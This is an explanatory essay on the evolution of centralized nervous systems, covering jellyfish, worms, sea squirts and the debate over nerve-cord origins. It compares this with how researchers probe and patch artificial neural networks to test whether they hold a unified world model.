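# Evolutionary pressures and centralized world models in animals and AI

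## What a centralized world model is in animals and machines

A centralized world model is a single internal model of the surroundings that many different behaviours share. An animal that has one can learn while feeding that a stream has flooded its usual path, and use that fact later when it flees from a predator. Without one, the animal may have to learn about the flood again for each thing it does. Biologists ask which ways of life produced such models and which produced brains, since the two may have different histories. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ask which training tasks and surroundings lead an artificial network to form one model of its world, and which leave it with a collection of unrelated rules of thumb.

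### Nerve nets, ganglia and brains

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals along thin extensions and passes them to other cells, mostly at junctions called synapses. Sponges and placozoans (tiny, flat marine animals) have no neurons, but nearly all other animals have them. In a nerve net, such as a jellyfish's, neurons are spread through the body in a mesh. In a ganglion, they form a compact cluster, with the cell bodies on the outside and the extensions meeting in the core. A nerve cord is the most prominent strand of nervous tissue running lengthwise through an animal, and a brain is the most prominent cluster of neurons at its front end. These definitions follow *Invertebrate neurophylogeny* (Richter, Loesel and colleagues, 2010), a glossary that defines terms by structure alone because physiologists know what the parts do in only a few well-studied groups.

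Nervous systems are centralized to different degrees. Jokura and Jékely (2026) point out in *Revisiting nerve nets* that even Hydra, a freshwater polyp with a nerve net, has a ring of neurons around its mouth. An animal with a nerve net can still coordinate its movements. The jellyfish Clytia, for example, folds the edge of its bell inward to bring food to its mouth. Jokura and Jékely describe a simulation of the neurons responsible, in which each neuron excites only those close to it and there is no centre. The simulated activity closely matched recordings from the living animal.

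### World models, habits and plans

A world model is internal structure that an animal or machine can use to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a probability, p(s′, o′, r | s, a), where s is the current state of the surroundings, a is the action, s′ is the state that follows, o′ is what the senses will then register, and r is the reward. For a rat at a fork in a tunnel, s might be "at the fork", a might be "turn left", and s′ might be "in the chamber with the grain". In the dark, where the senses reveal only part of the state, the rat has to infer s from what it has sensed and done so far.

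Planning means working out the likely results of several actions before choosing one, and it needs a model of this kind. A model-free learner keeps only a record of which action has been rewarded in which situation, such as turning left at the fork. The two methods can produce identical behaviour as long as nothing changes. But if the grain moves to the right-hand chamber and the rat discovers this by coming in through another entrance, a planner will turn right on its next visit to the fork, while a model-free learner will keep turning left until enough unrewarded trips weaken the habit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called creatures that learn by conditioning Skinnerian, and those that add an internal model Popperian (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023, *Transitions in cognitive evolution*).

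Researchers disagree on how much a world model must contain. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn from reward, the term often means only predictors of the next state and the reward, according to Zidan and colleagues; elsewhere it means a general simulator that can also answer "what if" questions. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only a suitable internal record of the present state of the world, without any prediction of what actions will do. A network can therefore meet their definition without meeting either of the others.

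### Three senses of "centralized"

Anatomical centralization is the gathering of neurons into ganglia, nerve cords or a brain. Central control means that decisions about action pass through one part of the system, which directs the rest. A unified world model is a single model that many behaviours share, so a fact learned for one is available to the others. An animal or a network could instead have several models, each good for one purpose. Li and colleagues call a model that operates only in some situations a "local world model", and speculate that general-purpose networks may contain no broader model.

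Writers often conflate the different senses of "centralized." In *Of Circuits and Brains*, Martinez and Sprecher (2020) define a brain as an organ that exerts centralized control over the rest of the body. On that definition, a zoologist who reports that an animal has a brain also reports central control, even without having tested what directs the limbs. Yet Martinez and Sprecher grant that a central processor would not need its neurons packed together.

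Three imaginary animals show that the different senses of "centralized" can occur separately. The first has anatomical centralization without central control. It is a crawler with a large, dense brain at its front end that only analyses smells and regulates digestion. Each leg has its own circuit that detects the ground and controls when the leg steps, and the crawler goes wherever the combined pushing of its legs takes it.

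A hypothetical swimmer could have a single command centre that makes every decision using a ranked list of rules. It dives if a shadow falls; if not, it swims towards any food it smells; otherwise, it drifts. Its control is fully centralized, but it has no world model because nothing in it predicts anything. Real flatworms resemble it in one respect. Barron and colleagues describe the brain of such simple animals as a "master controller" in which signals run mostly one way, from the sense organs to the commands. Unlike the swimmer, though, flatworms also learn.

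The last animal is a floater with a nerve net and no ganglia. The net's connections store a map of nearby currents and feeding grounds, and each patch of muscle uses that map to control its own contractions. This animal has a unified world model without anatomical centralization or central control.

The floater is physically improbable because signals would cross the mesh slowly and keeping one map up to date throughout the body would take a lot of wiring. The three kinds of centralization may well occur together in practice for reasons like these, but that is a claim about how animals evolved, and it needs separate evidence.

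### The one-changed-fact test

A unified world model is harder to observe than a brain, which anatomists can see, or a command centre, which physiologists can look for by cutting connections and watching what the body still does. A working test is to change one fact about an animal's surroundings, let the animal discover the change during one behaviour, and see whether every other behaviour that depends on that fact changes too.

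Suppose two foragers live on identical plots. Each plot has a burrow and a patch of seeds, separated by a rock wall with a narrow gap in it and a longer way around the end. The first forager has separate rules for feeding and fleeing, which it learned on different occasions. It goes from the burrow through the gap to the seeds to feed, and flees from the seeds back through the gap to the burrow whenever a shadow passes. The second forager has a map of the plot and uses it to plan both its feeding trips and its escapes.

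One morning both foragers set out to feed, find a stone blocking the gap, and reach the seeds by the long way round. Then a shadow passes and they flee. The second forager takes the long way at once, because it plans its escape from a map that no longer shows an opening at the gap. The first forager runs straight at the stone, because finding the gap blocked changed only its feeding rule and not its fleeing rule.

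Only the first escape counts, because that escape can itself change the fleeing rule. The animal must also be unable to see or smell the stone from the seeds, or it could avoid the gap without a map. A simpler explanation for success is that finding the gap shut may have made the gap itself unpleasant, so that the animal now avoids it whatever it is doing. A second experiment can separate the two explanations by replacing the stone with a ledge in the gap that the animal can drop down on its way home but cannot climb on its way out. Both foragers again find on a feeding trip that they cannot get through, and a shadow again passes while they eat.

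| Internal arrangement | First escape after the stone | First escape after the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | Through the gap (fails) | Through the gap |
| Separate rules and a shared dislike of the gap | Long way round | Long way round |
| Shared map | Long way round | Through the gap |

Only an animal that predicts what each route will allow avoids the gap in one case and uses it in the other.

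Failure is harder to interpret than success. An animal may have a shared map and still flee by habit, because it has no time to work out a route while being hunted. The result can also be partial, as when an animal uses the same map for feeding and fleeing but not for courtship. Unification is then a matter of degree, which depends on how many behaviours a single discovery affects.

### Selection pressures and comparisons between species

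A selection pressure is a feature of an animal's way of life that leads animals with some inherited traits to leave more offspring than those without them. If foragers on broken ground survive better when they can find a new route, broken ground is a selection pressure for any inherited wiring that helps them find one. Biologists can't watch nervous systems evolve over hundreds of millions of years, so they compare living species. If several lineages evolved larger brains after they began hunting, and their stationary relatives did not, hunting is a plausible cause.

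Such comparisons go wrong when they treat every species as independent evidence. Related species are similar partly because they inherited traits from a common ancestor. Standard statistical tests assume independent data points, so they overstate the significance of patterns across species, as Felsenstein (1985) showed in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia reproduce his worst case, in which two traits appear strongly correlated across 40 species. The species form two groups of 20 close relatives, and the traits are uncorrelated within each group. One group's ancestor happened to have high values of both traits, the other's had low values, and each passed its values on. The correlation across all 40 species therefore reflects a single difference between two ancestors.

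Felsenstein's remedy, the method of independent contrasts, compares sister species, then sister groups, and so on down the family tree. It uses the differences between them, rather than the species' own trait values, to test whether the two traits tended to change together at each split. *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* (2016) lists the method's main assumptions: that the branching order is accurate, that the branch lengths are correct, and that the traits evolve as the statistical model supposes.

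Two species can have similar brains through common ancestry or through convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve separately in different lineages. Only convergence adds an independent observation, so the number of observations is the number of times brains evolved separately. That number may be small even though thousands of species have brains.

Even a sound correlation doesn't establish what selection acted on. Barron and colleagues stress that selection cannot favor a change for its future benefits. A change in wiring has to be useful when it arises, perhaps only by making the nervous system more efficient or more robust, and it may later make new abilities possible. The pressure that gathered neurons into a brain may therefore differ from the pressure that gave the brain an internal map.

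### Training a network and reading its activity

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training usually begins with random weights. The network produces an output, a formula scores the error, and an algorithm calculates a small change to every weight that would reduce the error. The algorithm makes these changes and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. When the network controls a robot or a game character, a reward replaces the error score. The training environment is everything the network encounters during training, such as a simulated maze, a set of opponents or a body of text, together with the goals that determine its score. Engineers choose the environment and the scoring formula, but the training process sets the weights, and engineers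 cannot tell by inspection what the finished weights do.

Some engineers build in a separate component for predicting the next state, so they know where the world model is. In model-free training nobody builds one in, but one may form anyway. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small model trained to read a given fact from the network's internal activity. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that a network steers by camera. As the robot moves, a researcher could record the network's activity together with the robot's true position on the floor plan, then train a probe on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. If the probe gets the new positions right, the activity contains information about position.

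Finding that information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe reveals a correlation between the network's activity and the fact. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether probes can find information a network doesn't need. They trained networks on data in which some property of the sentences never varied, which made it useless for the task, and probes could still learn to read the property from the networks. Li and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a network has a world model in one part of its activity but its output depends only on another part.

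A powerful probe may also reach high accuracy by memorizing examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs, trains the probe again and subtracts the second accuracy from the first. A probe that scored 90 per cent on the true labels and 88 per cent on the random ones would reveal almost nothing about the network. Low accuracy does not prove that the network lacks the information, which may be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

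Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out whether it uses a fact. One method is to erase the fact from the network's activity. If h is that activity, written as a list of numbers, and w is the direction in it that the probe reads, then replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w prevents that probe from recovering the fact. If the vacuum cleaner then starts bumping into furniture, that is evidence that it was using the record of its position, provided the erasure did not damage other information. If its behavior doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

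Other methods replace the true value with a false one. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever studied a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote favourable text when they held the unit at one value and unfavourable text when they held it at another. Activation patching extends this idea by copying part of the network's activity from one situation into another and checking whether the output changes to match.

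Patching lets a researcher run the one-changed-fact test inside a machine. The researcher can leave the simulated gap open, overwrite the network's record of it from "open" to "shut", and see whether the agent takes the long way round both when feeding and when fleeing. If it does so only when feeding, its fleeing does not depend on that record, even if a probe can read the state of the gap from it perfectly.

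## How often nervous systems became centralized

Zoologists disagree about whether neurons gathered into brains several times during evolution. Unless they did, comparing species can't reveal why. Most of the disagreement concerns one extinct animal, the last common ancestor of the bilaterians. Bilaterians are animals whose left and right sides mirror each other, at least when young. They include insects, vertebrates, starfish and annelids (segmented worms such as the earthworm). Their closest relatives are the cnidarians, which include jellyfish, sea anemones and Hydra. Comb jellies, which look like jellyfish but are not closely related to them, probably branched off much earlier.

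### Nerve nets, nerve rings and eye-bearing centres

Many biologists picture a nerve net as a random mesh. Jokura and Jékely formalize this picture as a null hypothesis, using a random graph in which n neurons share M connections and every pair is equally likely to be connected. Their example has 200 neurons and 1,990 connections. Since there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs, any two neurons have a one-in-ten chance of a direct connection, however far apart they are in the animal.

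Real nerve nets have more structure than a mesh with no direction. In a small Hydra, the net lining the gut has 20 neurons, and each connects only to its immediate neighbours. The sea anemone Nematostella has at least 18 types of neuron, and many neurons grow their extensions in a preferred direction. In one tube-dwelling relative of the anemones, only about 3 per cent of the synapses between neurons are two-way, the kind that would suit a directionless mesh.

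Jokura and Jékely also find some condensation in every animal that has a nerve net. Nematostella has a nerve ring around its mouth, with clumps that resemble ganglia. Box jellyfish go much further, with four sensory centres, called rhopalia, spaced around the bell. Each contains two camera-like eyes with lenses, four simpler eyes, a small weight for sensing gravity, and a dense core of nerve fibres that links these organs. The rhopalia also set the rhythm of swimming, and a ring nerve around the bell carries signals between them. A box jellyfish's nervous system is thus quite centralized anatomically, but in four places, with no single cluster that an anatomist would call the brain.

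Comb jellies are harder to classify. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems* (2023), Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues found that neurons in the net under the skin share one continuous membrane, whereas other animals' neurons meet at junctions. Comb jellies also have a sense organ, the aboral organ, at the end of the body opposite the mouth, with a small nerve net of its own. In 2026 Anna Ferraioli, Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues identified 17 cell types in this organ, 11 of them previously unknown, according to the University of Bergen's *This marine animal is making researchers rethink the origin of the brain*. The team likens the organ to an elementary brain. Many of the genes that lay out other animals' bodies are present in comb jellies but active in very different patterns, which the team takes as a sign that the organ evolved independently.

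Yet *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* (2025), which Burkhardt co-wrote with Jokura, Jékely and others, describes comb jellies as lacking a centralized nervous system. The study mapped the wiring of a young animal's gravity sensor, which is inside the same organ. The sensor's nerve net consists of three large neurons, which send signals to the cells that sense tilt but don't connect directly to muscles or to the beating combs that drive swimming. The net therefore seems to coordinate the sensor, and there is little sign that it controls the body. The two descriptions are compatible if the organ is a local cluster of neurons and sensory cells but not a control centre.

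Whether the aboral organ of comb jellies counts as a separate origin of centralization depends partly on where comb jellies belong on the animal family tree. *A blastoporal organizer in a ctenophore* (Kremnyov, Lebedeva and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the sister group of all other animals, a placement that some zoologists still dispute. If it is right, either neurons evolved twice or sponges and placozoans lost them. If neurons evolved twice, the aboral organ must have evolved separately. It probably did even if sponges and placozoans lost their neurons, unless the ancestor of all animals already had a nerve centre.

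### Bilaterians with nets, cords and brains

Vertebrates have a brain and a hollow nerve cord along the back. Insects and most annelids have a brain and a cord of ganglia along the belly. Other bilaterians fit neither plan.

Nervous systems vary widely among the xenacoelomorphs, a group of small marine worms covered in beating hairs called cilia. Xenoturbella has only a nerve net at the base of its skin. Meara stichopi has nerve cords near its back as well, Nemertoderma westbladi has them near its belly, and the acoel Isodiametra pulchra has four pairs at different heights around the body. Jokura and Jékely conclude that cords probably condensed several times within the group. The nervous systems of the acoel Hofstenia and the parasitic Meara instead became more diffuse than those of their ancestors.

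Acorn worms, which burrow in sand and mud, are more closely related to vertebrates than insects are. Most of their nervous system is a net in the skin, with modest cords along the back and belly. In *Molecular characterization of nervous system organization in the hemichordate acorn worm Saccoglossus kowalevskii*, Andrade López, Pani and colleagues (2023) traced individual neurons and found mostly sensory cells with very long extensions and few candidates for interneurons, the cells that pass signals between other neurons. They could not draw a clear line between central and peripheral parts, although an earlier team had called the cord along the back a genuine central nervous system. Andrade López and colleagues suspect that zoologists expect such a line because they have mostly studied animals with well-developed heads.

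Echinoderms, such as starfish, sea urchins and brittle stars, have a nerve net under the skin and five nerve cords that radiate from a ring around the mouth. *Antero-posterior patterning in the brittle star Amphipholis squamata* describes ten ganglia along the ring in young brittle stars, five at the bases of the arms and five between them. Echinoderm neurons are more varied than this simple layout suggests. In *Single-nucleus profiling highlights the all-brain echinoderm nervous system*, Paganos, Ullrich-Lüter and colleagues (2025) sorted the cells of young sea urchins by their active genes and distinguished 29 families of neurons, including 15 types of light-sensitive cell.

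The phrase "all-brain" in that title means that genes typical of the head and brain in vertebrates are active all over the sea urchin's body. It does not mean that the neurons are gathered in one place, and the Museum für Naturkunde Berlin, in its announcement of the study, includes sea urchins among animals without a centralized brain. A sea urchin can score low on anatomical centralization even if it has brain-like cells throughout its body.

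### Matching genes in worms and vertebrates

The main evidence that the bilaterian nerve cord evolved only once comes from embryos. As a cord forms, certain genes become active in long parallel bands on either side of the midline, and each band produces particular kinds of neuron. In *Molecular architecture of annelid nerve cord* (2007), Denes, Jékely and colleagues mapped these bands in the annelid *Platynereis* and found that they match those in the vertebrate spinal cord.

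Nearest the midline, the genes nkx2.2 and nkx6 are both active, and serotonin-releasing neurons form. In the next band, nkx6 overlaps with pax6, and motor neurons form. Bands farther out, with pax6, pax3/7 and msx, give rise to interneurons and sensory neurons. Flies have a similar but looser arrangement. Denes and colleagues argued that such a detailed match between worms and vertebrates was unlikely to have evolved twice, so their common ancestor must have had a centralized cord with the same bands. On this view, acorn worms and other animals without such a cord lost it.

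But *Platynereis* is only one annelid, and researchers had not examined most bilaterian groups. Martín-Durán, Pang and colleagues (2018), in *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords*, looked for the bands in nine more species from across the bilaterian family tree. These included a rotifer (a microscopic aquatic animal), a ribbon worm and two brachiopods, which have clam-like shells.

| Animals | Nervous system in the trunk | Ordered bands of gene activity? |
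|---|---|---|
| Four xenacoelomorphs | Net, with or without cords in various positions | No |
| Rotifer | Two cords along the belly and further side nerves | No; most of the genes are active only in the brain |
| Two brachiopods, as larvae | A belly cluster of serotonin neurons in one, none in the other | Yes, in the skin of both |
| Ribbon worm | Two cords along the belly | Partly; three genes line up with the cords |
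| The annelid Owenia | One cord along the belly | No; the arrangement differs from that in Platynereis |

Owenia is the strongest evidence against the single-origin argument. It and Platynereis inherited their nerve cords from a common annelid ancestor, yet Owenia's cord forms without the same bands. The brachiopod larva without the serotonin cluster has the bands but lacks the nervous tissue they are supposed to organize. Because the bands and the cord can each occur without the other, finding the bands in two distantly related animals is weak evidence that their ancestor had a cord.

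The ribbon worm fits less well, because its bands line up with its cords and with some of the expected types of neuron, much as in Platynereis and vertebrates. Martín-Durán and colleagues suggest that the early bilaterians had small sets of interacting genes that divided the skin into zones, and that several lineages later came to use those sets to build nerve cords. This would explain why the same genes recur in cords that evolved separately. The match is also consistent with a single origin, if the ribbon worm kept part of an ancestral pattern that the others lost.

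*Expression of NK cluster genes in the onychophoran Euperipatoides rowelli* (2018) reports that the band genes are active in velvet worms, soft-bodied relatives of insects and spiders, but bear no relation to their nerve cords. If the common ancestor had the pattern, either velvet worms, nematodes and several other lineages each lost it, or an early ancestor of velvet worms, nematodes and insects lost it and the insects' lineage evolved it again. Martín-Durán and colleagues prefer convergence because it needs fewer changes. This reasoning holds only if lineages gain such a pattern about as easily as they lose it. If gains are much rarer, one origin followed by many losses may still be more likely.

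The arrangement of ganglia also suggests convergence. Insects and many annelids have nervous systems shaped like rope ladders, with a pair of ganglia in each segment, and zoologists once took this as a sign that the two groups were closely related. *Immunolocalization of serotonin in Onychophora argues against segmental ganglia* (2007) found no such ganglia in velvet worms, and cited work suggesting that the earliest annelids lacked them too. The rope ladder therefore probably evolved twice, though both lineages could still have inherited a simpler nerve cord.

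In *Nervous system centralization as the evolutionary scaffold for body segmentation*, Alon and Chipman (2026) argue that the first bilaterians had a small, simple brain at the front, near the sense organs, and that complex brains and cords evolved from it separately in several lineages during the Cambrian period. This would explain both the genes these lineages share and the differences in their anatomy. But their review compares only arthropods (insects and their relatives), annelids and chordates (vertebrates and their relatives), which all have centralized nervous systems, so it provides little evidence on whether the ancestors of acorn worms or *Xenoturbella* also had the small brain.

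### A ring stretched into a cord

An older proposal puts the origin of centralization before the bilaterians. In 1880 the British embryologist Francis Balfour suggested that the ancestral nervous system was a ring around the mouth, like a jellyfish's. As the body grew longer, the ring would have stretched into a narrow loop. Its long sides would have become a pair of nerve cords, joined at the front and the back.

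Osamu Koizumi revived the idea in 2007 based on Hydra's nerve ring, and Jokura and Jékely now treat it as one possible history. They point to Nematostella's ring, with its ganglion-like clumps, as a model of the ancestral state. In many cnidarians, sensory cells run inwards like spokes and connect to neurons in the ring. Annelid larvae have a similar arrangement, with a belt of touch-sensitive cells whose extensions run towards the midline and form synapses on neurons there. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) also describes the mouth rings of cnidarians and bilaterians as likely related, but calls the exact relationship unclear.

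In Balfour's account, the bilaterian ancestor inherited a condensed nervous system, and nets without rings or cords evolved later. The evidence is weakened by the possibility that rings evolved more than once. Any animal that has to coordinate a circle of tentacles or a muscular throat would benefit from neurons arranged around it, so separate lineages could have evolved rings independently.

### Why "net" and "centralized" are poor labels

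Outgroup analysis is one way to infer an ancestor's traits. A researcher records a trait in each living group, including the groups that branched off just before the ancestor, and works out which ancestral state requires the fewest changes on the evolutionary tree. Northcutt (2013), in *Evolution of Centralized Nervous Systems*, applied this method to the nervous systems of living animals and concluded that the bilaterian ancestor had a diffuse nerve net and that brains evolved independently at least four times.

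Jokura and Jékely object that such analyses often classify a whole phylum (a major animal group, such as the annelids or the cnidarians) as either "nerve net" or "centralized". The choice of label can decide the result. Cnidarians are the nearest outgroup to the bilaterians, so labeling them "nerve net" because of the mesh in Hydra's body wall favors a diffuse ancestor. But if the researcher counts the nerve ring around Hydra's mouth, or the rhopalia of box jellyfish, the outgroup is partly centralized and the ancestor may have been too. No single label fits the xenacoelomorphs, which range from having a nerve net alone to having four pairs of nerve cords.

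Jokura and Jékely argue that the label "diffuse" is also misleading, because it describes the absence of a trait rather than a single trait that animals could share by inheritance. The nets of jellyfish, acorn worms and comb jellies differ in their cells and wiring. Centralized systems, by contrast, often share the bands of gene activity, which supporters of a single origin can cite as a positive resemblance. Jokura and Jékely's argument weakens the assumption that nets are ancestral, but the evidence from Owenia and the brachiopods still weakens the case based on the bands. Jékely was also an author of the 2007 study that first made that case from Platynereis.

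Jokura and Jékely propose measuring where each nervous system lies between a random mesh and a fully centralized one, rather than giving it one of two labels. The measurement would use where its neurons are, how varied they are, which way their extensions point and how they connect. Few nervous systems have been mapped in enough detail for this. The only comprehensive wiring diagram of a nerve net so far comes from the comb jelly's gravity sensor.

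Fossils cannot yet settle how often nervous systems became centralized. Northcutt reports that genetic estimates generally date the first bilaterians to between 600 and 700 million years ago. The early fish-like animals from Chengjiang in China, whose large eyes and paired nasal capsules suggest that they had brains, are about 525 million years old. The lineages leading to insects, annelids and vertebrates had separated long before then.

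### Learning from gains and from losses

The number of times brains evolved determines how many independent cases there are for testing why they evolved. Suppose that half of all animal lineages hunt, and that hunting has nothing to do with brains. If brains evolved four times, the chance that all four lineages hunted is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent, so finding four hunters out of four would be fair evidence that hunting mattered. If brains evolved once, the chance that the one lineage hunted is 50 per cent, so finding that it did would be almost no evidence. Any other trait of that ancestor, such as how it moved or what it ate, would be just as good a candidate explanation.

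If centralized nervous systems evolved only once, researchers would have to learn mainly from the lineages that lost them. If several lineages dispersed their neurons after taking up similar ways of life, that would suggest which conditions favor losing a brain. Jokura and Jékely think these changes are unlikely to be accidents, because nervous systems take a lot of resources and natural selection tends to limit wiring. They suggest that acoels and acorn worms have diffuse nets because cilia cover their whole bodies and neurons must reach all of them, whereas flatworms and ribbon worms that glide on a strip of cilia along the belly can manage with more centralized wiring. Such losses show which conditions maintain a brain, but different conditions may have first produced one.

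Some comparisons are possible whichever side is right. Bilaterians did not inherit the four nerve centres of box jellyfish, even if Balfour was right about the ring. On Alon and Chipman's account, a small brain evolved once and later grew separately in insects, annelids and vertebrates, which gives several cases of growth to compare. Xenacoelomorphs may be the most useful comparison, because they are close relatives that have different nervous systems but differ in fewer other ways.

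The position of xenacoelomorphs on the animal tree is uncertain. Martín-Durán and colleagues place them outside all other bilaterians, where a simple nerve net could be an ancestral feature. *Neurogenesis in directly and indirectly developing enteropneusts* lists them as possible relatives of starfish and acorn worms, in which case Xenoturbella's bare net might instead be a later simplification. Biologists also know little about how these worms' nets work, so they cannot yet say what abilities nerve cords add.

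## Does moving about require a brain?

A common explanation of why animals have brains is that they move. Written out, this mobility argument has four premises:

1. An animal that moves has to coordinate the parts of its body.
2. An animal that travels mostly forwards meets new things with its front end first, so its sense organs gather there.
3. The animal has to combine what its various senses detect into a single course of action, since it cannot turn left and right at once.
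4. A centre does this better than a net.

If all four hold, moving animals should tend to evolve a cluster of neurons near the front that directs the rest of the body. The argument would then explain anatomical centralization and central control, but not world models, because an animal can weigh a smell against a shadow without predicting anything.

### Sea squirts and parasites

The usual illustration is the sea squirt, a filter feeder that swims as a larva and spends its adult life attached to a rock. Dennett (1991) joked in *Consciousness Explained*, with a comparison to getting tenure, that the animal eats its brain once it takes root because it no longer needs one.

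Part of the story is true. The larva of *Ciona*, a widely studied sea squirt, is about a millimetre long and has about 170 neurons in its central nervous system, according to *Parallel visual circuitry in a basal chordate*. It swims upwards and away from light, and it responds to sudden dimming and to touch. When it settles, its tail shrinks away, along with the nerve cord and swimming muscles inside. *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks* reports that the animal also loses its light-sensing cells and most of its other neurons.

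But the animal then builds a second nervous system. Cells that line the larva's neural tube survive, act as stem cells and produce most of the neurons in the adult's brain, which biologists call the cerebral ganglion. Some larval neurons also survive. In *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate*, Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues (2024) gave a few neurons in the larva's "neck" a protein that changes permanently from green to red under ultraviolet light. They turned the protein red before the animals settled and later found red cells in the adult ganglion. These neurons probably later control the cilia that drive water through the gill slits.

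The adult's brain is also an order of magnitude bigger than the larva's, according to a review by Mackie and Burighel quoted on the blog NeuroDojo (2010). *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization* (Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues, 2026) maps gene activity in the adult ganglion and shows an outer cortex around an inner medulla. Most of the signalling between neurons seems to happen in the cortex. *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A* describes how the rebuilt nervous system regulates feeding, digestion and reproduction. Adults can still respond to changes in light by closing their siphons or releasing eggs and sperm.

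Sea squirts are poor evidence that brains exist for travel, because their brains grow after they stop travelling. They are not a clean counterexample either, since the adult's body is much larger than the larva's and its brain may have shrunk relative to its body. The nerve cord, which served the larva's swimming tail, disappears for good. Sea squirts therefore support a narrower claim, that animals lose the wiring for swimming when they stop swimming.

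Parasites offer similar evidence. The myxozoans, tiny parasitic relatives of jellyfish, have muscles but no nerves. *An option space for early neural evolution* (Jékely, Keijzer and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) calls them the only exception to the rule that animals have both muscles and nerves or neither. But parasites tend to lose many organs, so myxozoans may have lost their nerves for reasons that have little to do with movement. Hofstenia hunts, yet its nervous system became more diffuse, as the parasitic Meara's did. Sea anemones, which spend most of their lives in one place, have kept a nerve ring.

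### Cilia, muscles and Keijzer's skin brain

Whether an animal needs neurons to move depends on what moves its body. Placozoans have no neurons and glide on cilia. Jékely and colleagues explain that neighbouring cilia coordinate their beating on their own, because each one pushes water against the next as it beats. This works as long as the cells all faced the right way when the body formed. Some sponge larvae also steer by light without neurons, using light-sensitive cells whose long cilia act as rudders. Neurons make cilia more responsive to the senses. For example, in the larva of the annelid Platynereis, a single giant neuron can stop all the cilia at once.

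Muscle is harder to coordinate than cilia. A sheet of muscle moves an animal only if its regions contract in a suitable order, and the physics of muscle doesn't guarantee that order. Large animals can't rely on cilia instead, because cilia become too weak and inefficient as a body grows. The need for coordination is therefore a good reason for a muscular animal to have neurons, but not by itself a reason to gather them together.

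In *Moving and sensing without input and output*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2015) proposes that nervous systems first coordinated sheets of muscle and only later linked specialized senses to action. He calls this the skin brain thesis. Most accounts instead begin with a neuron that links a sensor to a muscle, and then add more sensors, more muscles and more neurons between them.

Keijzer divides the process into two phases. In the first, an early animal had a skin of contractile cells that passed chemical signals to their immediate neighbours, so the same tissue generated the pattern of movement and carried it out. In the second, some cells grew extensions that reached past their neighbours, forming a nerve net. Muscles could then move deeper into the body and neurons could gather in clusters, because neither had to stay next to the cells they worked with.

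The skin brain would also have given the animal a sense of touch without any touch organs. The net had to monitor and correct each contraction to keep the overall pattern in order despite growth, injury and changes in temperature. A stone that blocked a contraction would have disturbed the pattern in the same way, so the animal could detect the shape of the ground beneath it by moving.

Keijzer presents this as a hypothesis, and no living animal is known to have the signalling skin of the first phase. Jokura and Jékely describe simulations by de Wiljes and colleagues in which even short extensions growing in random directions helped waves of contraction spread across a large surface. These simulations make the second phase plausible but don't show that it happened. Other biologists think that chemicals diffusing through the body coordinated early animals before any wiring did. If Keijzer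 is right, movement explains why animals have neurons, but brains still need a separate explanation.

### How Clytia feeds itself

Clytia, a transparent jellyfish about a centimetre wide, has no brain but coordinates its muscles with about 10,000 neurons. When one of its tentacles catches a shrimp, the jellyfish stops swimming, folds that side of its bell inwards and bends its mouth towards the food. In *A genetically tractable jellyfish model for systems and evolutionary neuroscience* (Weissbourd, Momose and colleagues, 2021), the jellyfish observed eventually ate 52 of the 54 shrimp they caught.

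The team engineered one class of neurons, about 80 per cent of the nerve net in the bell, to produce an enzyme that turns a harmless drug into a poison. After a day in the drug, the jellyfish had lost these neurons and could no longer fold their bells to feed, but they could still swim and crumple up in defence. Separate sets of neurons in one animal therefore seem to run different behaviours.

Surgery showed that feeding depends little on any one part of the jellyfish's body. A bell without its mouth kept trying to pass shrimp to the hole where the mouth had been. A detached wedge with some tentacles, a slice of the bell and the mouth could still pass a shrimp from the edge to the mouth.

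The sectors of an intact jellyfish still influence one another. When several tentacles had caught shrimp, the animal delivered the shrimp one after another more often than chance would explain. Jellyfish that had not eaten for a day passed food faster, and those releasing eggs stopped folding spontaneously. Activity began in the nerve ring at the edge of the bell and spread inwards, and a bell without its edge no longer folded in response to shrimp extract.

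Weissbourd and colleagues then simulated the net with different wiring. In one version, neurons excited each other less the farther apart they were around the bell. In another, neurons formed separate groups with no links between them. The versions that best matched the recordings combined the two, with sparse links between near neighbours and stronger links within groups. The version with only separate groups matched worst, because in the living animal the edges of the active patch shift from one fold to the next. Jokura and Jékely describe the result as coordination through local connections alone, which leaves out the groups, but none of the versions had a centre.

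### How box jellyfish steer and learn

Clytia starts feeding when it senses a touch or a taste at one point on its bell. The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, has to use its eyes while it swims. It is the size of a fingernail and lives among mangrove roots, where the tiny crustaceans it eats gather in shafts of light. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* explains that its skin is only one cell thick, so rough roots can injure it. When the jellyfish approaches a root, it pulses faster and delays the contraction on the side nearest the root. The opening of the bell bulges out on that side, and the animal turns away.

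A box jellyfish does all this without having its sense organs at one end. Its eyes are in its four rhopalia, each of which *Setting the Pace* treats as a separate centre for integrating information. Body shape therefore matters as well as movement, and the premise about front ends fits worms and fish, which have a fixed front, better than it fits a round animal that may have to dodge in any direction.

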